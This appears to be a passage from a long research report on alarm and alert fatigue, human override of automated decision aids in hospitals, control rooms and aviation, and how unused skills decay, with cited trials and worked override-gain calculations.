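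Timing and relevance matter as well as quantity. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one clinician described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and getting an alert about something else. The interviews also included the remark that useless alerts caused no fatigue because nobody relied on them. Staff sometimes even switch alarms off, according to *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review in which 30 of 48 studies of alerts reported mainly negative effects.

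### Alerts that seem to save lives

Hospitals have had better results with alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, which pooled 18 studies, found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system. Some of that difference may come from other improvements in care. *Digital innovation in healthcare*, a study of 718,000 patients in England's National Health Service, found lower odds of death afterwards in all three hospital groups that introduced a sepsis screening tool. After the researchers adjusted for earlier trends, the fall was significant in only two.

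Alerts that are mostly false can still be useful if they are rare and somebody has time to check them. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) describes a sepsis model used in two American emergency departments. The model caught 80% of cases. Only 20% of its alerts were true, close to the hypothetical 15%, but each nurse received an average of just 1.65 alerts a month. Deaths from sepsis were 1.9 percentage points lower than a statistical estimate of what they would have been without the model. Patients received antibiotics sooner only when the nurse acknowledged the alert and intended to tell a physician immediately.

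Hospitals can also have someone other than ward staff check the alerts. In a programme at 19 American hospitals, software calculated each ward patient's risk every hour, and nurses at a remote centre reviewed the high scores. The nurses contacted the hospital's rapid response team if they were concerned, so ward staff did not have to sort out the false alarms. Among patients who reached the alert threshold, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower at hospitals with the programme than at those still waiting for it. The hospitals that started first may also have been better prepared in other ways.

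Taj and colleagues conclude that the benefit of such systems appears to depend as much on how hospitals route and act on alerts as on the model's accuracy. In *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) recommend adjusting thresholds, ranking alerts by urgency and suppressing alerts about patients staff are already treating.

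The best randomised evidence comes from a trial of AI that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs). Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, randomised 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan under the care of 39 physicians. In one group, the physician received an AI report and a warning if the ECG suggested a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of these patients died, compared with 4.3% of the control group, or about one death fewer for every 140 patients.

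The alert flagged only about a tenth of patients, and most of the benefit was among them. It also gave physicians information they could not easily see for themselves. The flagged patients received more intensive care, but Lin and colleagues do not know exactly how the alert reduced deaths. The estimated reduction in risk is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 30%.

Another Taiwanese trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested an alert for hearts that pump too weakly. Doctors diagnosed more cases with the alert, but deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly (4.3% with it and 4.5% without). Good alerts can evidently help patients, but neither trial shows whether doctors recognised when an alert was wrong.

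### 275 alarms in 11 minutes

Control rooms can have too many alarms, the opposite problem from an emergency department where each nurse receives one or two sepsis alerts a month. On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales and disturbed several of its units. In one, the outlet valve of a distillation vessel stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in, much as in the hypothetical column with the stuck gauge. The liquid eventually overloaded the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and a corroded pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

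In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that there were too many alarms and that the company had prioritised them badly. About 87% of the alarms on the system were labelled high priority, so the label was of little use for deciding which to deal with first. The displays also had no overview where the operators could compare what was entering the vessel with what was leaving it.

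No course could have taught two people to read, understand and act on an alarm every 2.4 seconds. But the disturbance had lasted about five hours by then, so the final flood of alarms cannot explain the whole failure. The inspectors also criticised the training for not preparing the operators for a long, stressful upset.

### Alarm limits and how engineers meet them

Five years later, a British association of industrial equipment users published a guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191. An American standard, ISA-18.2, followed in 2009. Both give targets for how many alarms one operator should receive.

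| Situation | Target for one operator |
|---|---|
| Steady running | About one alarm every 10 minutes (roughly 150 a day); two is the most that is manageable |
| After a major upset (EEMUA 191) | No more than 10 alarms in the first 10 minutes |
| Over a month or more (ISA-18.2) | More than 10 alarms in no more than about 1% of ten-minute periods |
| Priorities (ISA-18.2) | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |

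At Milford Haven, each operator's share of the final alarm flood was about 125 alarms per ten minutes, more than 12 times the target. The targets are recommendations based mainly on industrial experience, not on experiments measuring how many faults operators caught. An operator might cope with 15 simple alarms but not five obscure ones.

Engineers meet these targets mainly through alarm rationalisation. A team that includes operators and process engineers goes through the plant's alarms one by one, asking what causes each alarm, what the operator should do about it, how long she has and what will happen if she does nothing. ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response, so if the operator has nothing to do, the team removes the alarm or turns it into a log entry.

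The team then sets each remaining alarm's priority by how severe the consequences would be and how much time operators have to respond. It adds a short delay or a margin to alarms that would otherwise sound repeatedly when a reading hovers around its limit. It also suppresses alarms that are irrelevant in the plant's current state, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that operators have deliberately stopped. It records its reasons so that engineers do not later restore the alarms it removed.

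At the hypothetical refinery, the team might delete three alarms that all report the same stopped pump. It might also add an alarm that sounds when flow into the column has exceeded flow out for several minutes. The operator would then learn about the stuck gauge without having to think of comparing the flow meters herself.

### Education compared with redesign

Few trials have compared staff education directly with better alarms. A trial that Steven Simon and colleagues reported in 2006 came close. It tested software that warned doctors in 15 American primary-care clinics about drugs unsuitable for older people. The earlier version gave the warning whatever the patient's age, and the new one gave it only for older patients. All the clinics received the new version, and seven also held group education sessions for their doctors. The sessions had no measurable effect on prescribing. The new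 version preserved the improvement in prescribing achieved with the old one and spared doctors many false alerts. However, the sessions covered prescribing, not how to judge an alert.

Hospitals have greatly reduced the number of alarms from bedside monitors by changing the monitors' settings. Staff on a cardiac ward at Boston Medical Center widened the heart-rate limits and silenced alarms that required no action. The number of audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000, and the staff reported no harm to patients from missed events. The study had no comparison ward, and a fall in alarms does not prove that nurses responded better to the remaining alarms.

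Education can help too. In a randomised trial in China, nurses who took a course on managing monitor alarms later scored lower on an alarm-fatigue questionnaire than nurses who did not. But such courses usually teach nurses to adjust alarm limits to each patient, so part of their effect may come from fewer alarms. The questionnaire also measured how nurses felt about alarms, not how many real emergencies they caught.

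The way software displays alerts can matter as much as their number. Two American hospitals used the same drug-interaction alerts, but only one ranked them by severity. Doctors there accepted 29% of the moderately severe alerts, compared with 10% at the other. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and higher acceptance is an improvement only if the alerts were right.

The evidence favours redesign, but mostly on measures such as the number of alarms and the share of alarms that staff accept. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned control rooms to either alarm rationalisation or operator training and then counted the faults each group missed.

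### What better alarms leave for training

Supporters of training accept most of this but reply that less frequent alarms make some skills more important. The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold at which the alarm sounds, but this also makes the alarm miss more real problems. Suppose the hospital with 10,000 patients raises its threshold, so that specificity rises from 95% to 99% but sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%. The number of alarms drops from 585 to 169, and the share that are true rises from 15% to 41%. But the alarm now misses 30 real cases instead of 10, and staff have to find these without its help.

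Real aids also miss many cases. The Taiwanese alert for weak hearts had a sensitivity of about 72%, so it missed more than a quarter of the patients it was meant to find. An operator who trusts a well-designed alarm may stop looking when it is silent. Some of the best evidence for failure-exposure training concerns this kind of failure. The AutoCAMS students who had practised with missed alarms checked more readings while the aid was quiet. An employer that cuts its alarms should therefore add practice with silent failures at the same time.

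Rationalisation does not eliminate alarm floods either. A power failure can push dozens of readings past their limits at once, and each alarm may be correct. Operators need to practise looking for a common cause, deciding which alarm to handle first and recognising when to stop diagnosing and shut the plant down. They can rarely learn this at work, because a well-run plant seldom has a flood. They also need to know which alarms the new system suppresses, or they may take the absence of an alarm as proof that nothing is wrong.

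Even critics of the present emphasis on human oversight do not rule out training. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that operators regularly work unaided, practice evaluating AI output and learn to notice their own fatigue. Green lists operator training among the measures that researchers should evaluate. The main disagreement is therefore about whether redesign or training should come first. The case for redesigning first is strong when the workload leaves operators no time to check or when almost every alarm is false, because practice under those conditions teaches them to ignore alarms.

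Employers can use the same simulator sessions to find out what needs fixing. If one crew misses a critical alarm during a simulated flood, that crew may need more practice, but if every experienced crew misses it, the engineers should change the alarm or the display before anyone schedules another course.

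## The case for allowing fewer overrides

Even after an employer has fixed the alarms and trained its staff, the aid may be right more often than the people who supervise it. Some researchers argue that those people should then override it less often. Operators at Three Mile Island would have done better to trust the machine than to cut back emergency pumps that had started correctly. So would the crew of the *Vincennes*, who reported that an airliner was descending and shot it down, although their system correctly showed it climbing.

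Supporters of this view want training to teach operators to override the aid less often. Some would give the aid full control, with no override, of tasks it clearly performs better than the operator.

Airlines already train pilots to avoid overriding their collision-avoidance system. In July 2002, two aircraft were converging over Überlingen in Germany. One crew's system instructed them to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend, and they obeyed the controller. The other crew followed their own system's instruction to descend. The aircraft collided, killing 71 people. The International Civil Aviation Organization then made clear that pilots must follow the system even if a controller contradicts it. The system gives the two crews opposite instructions, so if one crew overrides it, the other can cause a collision by following it correctly.

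### From Meehl to medicine

The argument for allowing fewer overrides is older than AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, on questions such as who would break parole or respond to treatment. In all but one of the about 20 studies he found, the formula did roughly as well as the experts or better. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly better in 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

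Meehl accepted that an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. For example, if a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. But in 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued that experts find such exceptions too often. They cited a study in which clinicians looked for signs of brain damage in patients' test results. A formula classified 83% of the patients correctly, compared with 58% for experienced clinicians. The clinicians improved to 75% when they could see the formula's answers, but they would have done better by always following it.

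In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors made the same case for medicine in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay in JAMA. They argue that AI alone is likely to give better care than physicians do, whether or not the physicians use AI, in tasks such as diagnosis, choosing tests and managing chronic disease. A physician who tries to correct the AI would then make care worse. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in some areas by 2030.

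*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) attributes the problem to two causes. Physicians lose skill as they rely on AI, and people, especially highly trained experts, distrust algorithms even after hearing that the algorithms are more accurate. The same operator can show both this distrust and automation bias, because someone who cannot tell good advice from bad will accept some of the bad and reject some of the good. Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who helped write the essay, have a financial interest in its conclusion because Neal runs Curai Health and Vinod has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

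The American Medical Association disagrees. Its chief executive said physicians "have to be in the loop" (Axios, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). But in a Utah pilot programme, a chatbot already renews prescriptions without needing a doctor's approval. Utah is the first state to allow this, and its medical board wants the programme halted (Constantin, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, 2026). State officials waived the laws that would have blocked it, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

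### When overrides pay

Whether an operator's overrides help depends on four numbers. Let *a* be the aid's accuracy, *c* the operator's catch rate, *r* the chance that her replacement for a wrong recommendation is right, and *f* her false override rate. The aid is wrong in a share 1 − a of cases. The operator catches a share c of those and puts a share r of the caught ones right, so her overrides correct (1 − a)cr of all cases. They also spoil af of all cases, because she rejects a share f of the right recommendations. If all errors cost the same:

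net gain per case = (1 − a)cr − af

Suppose she catches half of the aid's errors, replaces 80% of those with the right decision, and rejects 3% of the aid's right recommendations. If the aid is 95% accurate, it makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. She catches 25 and corrects 20, but she spoils 28.5 of the 950 right recommendations, so her overrides lose 8.5 correct decisions. If the aid is only 80% accurate, she corrects 80 errors and spoils 24 right recommendations, a gain of 56. Setting the net gain to zero gives the accuracy at which overrides stop paying:

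break-even accuracy = cr ÷ (cr + f) = 0.4 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 93%

A more accurate aid leaves less room for mistaken overrides. If the aid is 95% accurate, this operator breaks even when she rejects about 2.1% of its correct recommendations, but if it is 99% accurate, she breaks even at only about 0.4%.

The result also depends heavily on the operator. The hypothetical operators A and B each overrode a 95% accurate aid 60 times in 1,000 cases. If 80% of their replacements for the aid's wrong answers were right, A's overrides produced a net gain of 12 correct decisions and B's a net loss of 42. A limit on overrides would help B's employer and hurt A's. Telling both operators to override less may reduce their catch rates along with their false override rates, so an employer needs to measure both rates before encouraging restraint.

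But errors are seldom equally harmful. If following a wrong recommendation does K times as much harm as a mistaken override, the gain becomes K(1 − a)cr − af. With the original figures, overrides have a net benefit once K exceeds about 1.4 for a 95% accurate aid, or about 75 for a 99.9% accurate one. A ratio that high is realistic at a refinery, where an unnecessary shutdown loses some production and a missed error can cause an explosion.

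K can also be below 1. For example, wrongly switching off emergency cooling may do far more harm than letting it run when the reactor does not need it. If K is below 0.3, the same operator's overrides do more harm than good even when the aid is right only 80% of the time.

### People, aids and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination beat the person alone by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better.

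Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. For spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and people with the AI 69%. For identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the aid. If they are right, the result supports keeping operators skilled as much as restricting overrides by unskilled ones.

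The same team's update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI. The team used AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although other differences between the studies could explain that.

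Medical trials show a similar pattern. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). The median score was 76% for physicians who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, after statistical adjustment. GPT-4 is now long out of date, and the physicians had no training in using it.

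*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model, GPT-5, and counted how often people took its advice. The 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, gave up to three possible diagnoses for each complex case. In 178 answers, the participant was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. After seeing the advice, participants corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. Of the 69 answers that had been right at first, only one became wrong after wrong advice.

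Rejecting good advice therefore did far more damage in this trial than following bad advice. This is the best recent evidence for allowing fewer overrides, though it applies to some jobs better than others. The participants had committed to an answer before they saw GPT-5's, so they had a position to defend. An operator whose aid gives its answer first, or acts unless she stops it, may instead follow bad advice too often.

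*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, collects eight comparisons of physicians and AI. Three of them, including the 2023 trial, also tested physicians and AI working together. In the trial behind *From Tool to Teammate*, the clinician and the AI assessed the case independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed.

| Task and model | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone | Source |
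|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | Goh and colleagues |
| Treatment decisions, GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* |
| Diagnosis of published hard cases, PaLM 2 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* |
| Diagnosis with a joint summary, custom GPT | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% | *From Tool to Teammate* |
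| Kidney disease, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | Bentegeac and colleagues |

The AI alone scored highest in every row, but the gap was under one point for treatment decisions and was not statistically significant for the joint summary. How people and AI share the work evidently matters, so a poor result for one arrangement does not prove that people should withdraw.

The newest systems have larger leads over unaided physicians. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that a Microsoft system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares a system called Doctorina with eight physicians on primary-care cases. Doctorina's first-choice diagnosis matched the reference answer more often than the physicians' did in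 all five sets of cases, by 10 to 47 percentage points. These leads suggest a high *a*, but they do not measure how many of the systems' errors a physician would catch.

People can also add a lot when they edit an AI's work instead of choosing whether to accept it. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated the medical validity of texts about end-of-life care. They gave high marks to about 85% of the AI drafts that physicians had revised, 65% of the texts by physicians alone and 53% of those by AI alone. The 2024 meta-analysis similarly found losses when people chose between set options, as they do in most overrides, and signs of gains when they created something.

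### What happened after real overrides

Studies based on written cases don't show the consequences of a decision, and few researchers have tracked the outcomes of real overrides. Yan and colleagues did so in 2017 at an American hospital where software advised emergency doctors on CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. The software advised against scanning low-risk patients unless a blood test was abnormal. Doctors found clots on 270 of the 2,404 scans where they followed the advice (11.2%) and on 25 of the 589 where they overrode it (4.2%).

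The overrides led to about 23 clear scans for each clot they found. That could still be worthwhile, since an untreated clot can kill, while the main drawbacks of a scan are expense, time and a dose of radiation. But most of the doctors who overrode the software had skipped the blood test, which would probably have pointed to most of the same clots with fewer scans. A course on overriding less could have taught them to order the test first.

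Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations on whether to release defendants before trial. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and 10% did better. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found something similar at 15 companies that used a test to rank job applicants. Managers who more often hired against the test's ranking ended up with workers who left sooner.

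Judges and hiring managers have no second set of instruments and learn little about how their decisions turn out, so they may be worse at overriding than control-room operators. An employer that could identify the minority with good judgment might let them override freely and restrict the others.

### What average accuracy hides

Critics of this view reply that an aid's average accuracy can hide serious failures on unusual cases. Suppose an aid is 98% accurate on 950 ordinary cases and 40% accurate on 50 unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is about 95%, and at that level the operator with a 50% catch rate should stop overriding. But by the same formula, her overrides lose about 20 correct decisions on the ordinary cases and gain about 11 on the unusual ones. She should override sparingly on ordinary cases and freely on unusual ones, but she can do this only if she can tell them apart.

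In *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Toma and Yusupov (2026) describe classifiers that can fail completely on children's wrist X-rays because growing bones look different. They suggest using a second algorithm to flag patients who differ from those in the training data. They also share Bainbridge's worry that automation leaves people with the hardest cases and erodes the skill to handle them.

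Faulty inputs cause a similar problem, because an aid's accuracy in tests is a poor guide to its accuracy when its inputs are wrong. Gilbert + Tobin's *How typos can change your AI medical diagnosis* describes an MIT study which found that typos, stray spaces and the tone of a message can significantly reduce an AI's clinical accuracy. In Allegheny County, a technical fault corrupted some of the child-welfare algorithm's scores, and staff often overrode the errors.

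Operators may also know things that the aid does not. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, varied whether radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their accuracy, but the AI's predictions did not on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct such mistakes, it is usually best to assign each case either to a radiologist or to the AI. The experiment therefore supports the critics' point that operators can have useful extra information, but it also supports the advocates' case for allowing fewer overrides. Extra information does not always help. In Grove's review, experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person.

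The net-gain formula also treats each error as a separate event, but a widely used model can make the same error everywhere. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis model from the records company Epic. When Wong and colleagues tested the model at one of these hospitals in 2021, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. If each hospital had relied on its own doctors, their mistakes would have varied, and a second doctor might have caught some of them. A sudden rise in overrides at several hospitals may also give early warning that an update has gone wrong. A hospital that removes the override would have to check samples of the aid's decisions to get the same warning.

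Better diagnoses do not guarantee better health, either. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* responds to the JAMA essay with a trial in Kenyan clinics, where AI support improved how staff documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The essay cites a more favourable trial from 2023, in which patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care. Insulin dosing is a narrow task with a measurable target, so success at it does not show that an AI is ready to replace a physician.

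### Which settings suit fewer overrides

The case for fewer overrides is strongest in hospitals, at least for narrow tasks that staff repeat thousands of times and whose right answer later becomes known. A radiology department can measure all four numbers in the formula and set its rules accordingly. It can also give an AI system only part of the work. The chest X-ray system ChestLink reports scans that it classifies as normal and leaves the rest to radiologists. Even *Beyond autonomy* (2026), which argues against autonomous medical AI, puts ChestLink's sensitivity at 99.9%, meaning it would miss about one abnormal scan in 1,000. A radiologist who rechecked every scan it cleared might well raise more false alarms than she corrected errors.

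Allowing fewer overrides is least suited to air defense against aircraft. Nobody can be sure how accurate the aid will be in the next war, because the enemy will try to deceive it. All batteries run similar software, so the kind of misclassification behind the Patriot shootdowns could recur at any of them. A wrong decision to fire is also irreversible. Defense against ballistic missiles is a partial exception, because a crew may have no time to improve on the aid's decision.

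Control rooms need different rules for different overrides. An operator who doubts the aid's advice should be free to stop the process, because a needless shutdown does far less harm than an explosion. She should have much less freedom to bypass a protective system that shuts the plant down automatically, and many sites already require formal permission to do so. These rules work only if everyone knows which action is safe, and the operators at Three Mile Island did not.

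## How fast unused skills fade and how much practice keeps them

An employer who wants fewer overrides still needs operators who can make the remaining ones well, and they may lose that skill while relying on the aid. Regular practice without the aid is essential if the skill fades within months, but its cost is harder to justify if the skill lasts for years. In that case, a refinery might do better to spend the money on its alarms.

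### What the reviews of skill decay found

Skill decay is the loss of a learned skill through lack of use. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles about people who learned a task and then stopped doing it. The loss was practically zero (0.01 standard deviations) immediately after training. After more than a year it averaged 1.4 standard deviations, which means a typical person scored below about 92% of people who had just finished training.

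Corey Tatel and Phillip Ackerman's *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) drew on 1,344 results from 457 reports, covering only skills with a physical component, such as operating controls. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use, and speed by 0.06. If the loss is steady, a year without use would lower accuracy by 0.96 standard deviations and speed by 0.72.

| Time without use | Loss of accuracy (standard deviations) | Loss of speed (standard deviations) |
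|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 6 months | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 12 months | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Until half the gain from training is gone | About 6.5 months | About 13 months |

How fast a skill fades also depends on the type of task. Arthur and colleagues found that people lost cognitive skills faster than physical ones, and accuracy faster than speed. Overrides rely on cognitive skill and accuracy, because the operator has to notice that a reading is wrong and work out why. An operator who has not diagnosed a fault for six months may act almost as quickly as before but be wrong more often.

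Neither review's evidence matches an operator's job very well. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the results that Arthur and colleagues used, and Tatel and Ackerman left out purely mental skills. The people in these studies had also stopped doing the task, whereas someone who supervises an aid watches it do the task every day.

The reviews may also understate the skill loss that matters in an emergency, when an operator with twelve minutes to stop a column overfilling gets only one attempt. If a test allows several attempts, people relearn the skill as they take it, which raises their average score. Tatel and Ackerman warn researchers to separate this relearning from what people had retained.

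### What slows the loss

Arthur and colleagues cite earlier reviews concluding that overlearning, or practice that continues after the trainee can already do the task, influences retention most. In one study they cite, soldiers who kept practising after learning to take apart and reassemble a machine gun forgot less of the procedure later. Skills therefore fade quickly if a course ends as soon as each trainee has passed once.

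Spreading practice out also helps. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Distribution of Practice Effect* (Donovan and Radosevich, 1999) pooled 63 studies and found that people who practised in spaced sessions performed 0.46 standard deviations better than those who practised in one block, although the benefit seemed to depend on the task. So an employer with eight hours a year for practice would probably get more from four two-hour sessions than from one long day.

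People retain more when practice resembles the job, especially in what they do and less in how the equipment looks. The refinery operator may keep her skill better by comparing two flow meters on a plain screen than by watching an instructor point out the fault in a replica of the control room. Mental rehearsal also helps, especially with cognitive tasks, and costs almost nothing. On a quiet shift, an operator could ask herself how she would check the level if the gauge stuck.

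People show less forgetting on recognition tests, such as multiple-choice questions, than on tests that require them to recall the answer. An employer who relies on a multiple-choice quiz could therefore conclude that staff have kept a skill they can no longer perform.

### Resuscitation and practice intervals

Few researchers have randomly assigned professionals to different practice intervals. The best evidence concerns cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which hospital staff must perform well at short notice but may seldom need. CPR certificates commonly last two years, which appears to be far too long. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) cites a study in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying.

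In a Canadian trial published in 2019, Anderson, Sebaldt, Lin and Cheng assigned hospital staff to practise CPR on a manikin every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. After a year, 58% of the monthly group performed excellent CPR, compared with 26% of the three-month group, 21% of the six-month group and 15% of the yearly group. The monthly group also had the most practice in total, so the trial does not separate the benefit of shorter intervals from that of more sessions. For an employer choosing among these four schedules, though, the monthly one was clearly better.

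Some skills last longer. In 2011 Boet and colleagues found that anaesthetists could still perform an emergency airway procedure a year after a single simulator session. The anaesthetists' years of related experience may explain this.

CPR also differs from most overrides because the rescuer knows what to do and has to do it precisely, while an operator must first decide whether the aid is wrong. The trial therefore gives firm evidence about a hands-on skill but only suggestive evidence about judgment.

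### Pilots who still fly but seldom navigate

Airline pilots work with automation every day, so they are a closer match for operators of decision aids. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their control of the aircraft had declined little, but their memory for procedures and other thinking skills had deteriorated significantly.

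In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same division among working pilots. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, flew a simulator while the researchers switched off different parts of the automation.

The pilots could still fly by hand. During the arrival, without the autopilot or the display that shows which way to steer, they strayed off course on one of 48 assignments and missed the assigned speed on seven. With the automation on, they never strayed off course and missed the assigned speed on four, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying this way.

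The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. All had once learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it. Fifteen could tune the beacon and fly to it, so they remembered how to use the equipment. But six flew the wrong heading after an abandoned landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and only one finished the whole exercise without an error. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a mental picture of the aircraft's position is "flat-out intellectual work". Bainbridge expected operators to lose this kind of knowledge.

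The researchers then disabled the warning system and introduced faults in the instruments. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 12 left their assigned altitude because they disregarded the automated guidance and followed the broken altimeter. Those 12 included all five pilots who did not compare it with the other altimeters. These false overrides suggest that faded skills can lead operators to reject good advice as well as to accept bad advice. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots let the aircraft slow down until the stall warning went off, and eight of them set it off four or more times.

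Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suggest that pilots who closely follow what the computer is doing keep their own skill. That may be right, but people who concentrate well might be better at both following the computer and navigating. Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the experiment cannot prove that any of them had become worse.

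Seven pilots said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training, but they handled the three faults no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect the airlines drill only a few familiar failures. If so, more frequent sessions would not help unless the faults also varied.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen.

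*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. As part of a larger trial, the system was on some days and off on others. The paper compares colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

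Before the AI arrived, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, on the days without it, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The uncertainty follows from the size of the two groups:

standard error = √(0.284 × 0.716 ÷ 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 ÷ 648) ≈ 0.023

The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the true drop could be very small or more than a third of the original rate.

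The doctors did not find fewer dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was 0.062 before and 0.063 after, and they found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but most of the missed growths appear to have been minor.

### Objections and the authors' reply

Critics doubt that the AI caused the drop. The study was observational, and the centres became much busier, carrying out 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382, with and without AI, in the second. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argued that the extra workload might be responsible instead (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues had listed the increase as a limitation, explaining that Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting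 lists. They had no record of how long each inspection took, which might have shown whether the doctors were rushing.

The patients' median age also fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, but the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points, so some of the drop may have been a return to normal after an unusually good period.

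The results with AI add to the doubt. In the second period, doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, no better than they had done without it a few months earlier. Yet in a pooled analysis of 20 trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the rate by about eight percentage points. Either the doctors had begun to search less carefully whether or not they were using the aid, or the patients and the workload had changed in ways the adjustment did not account for.

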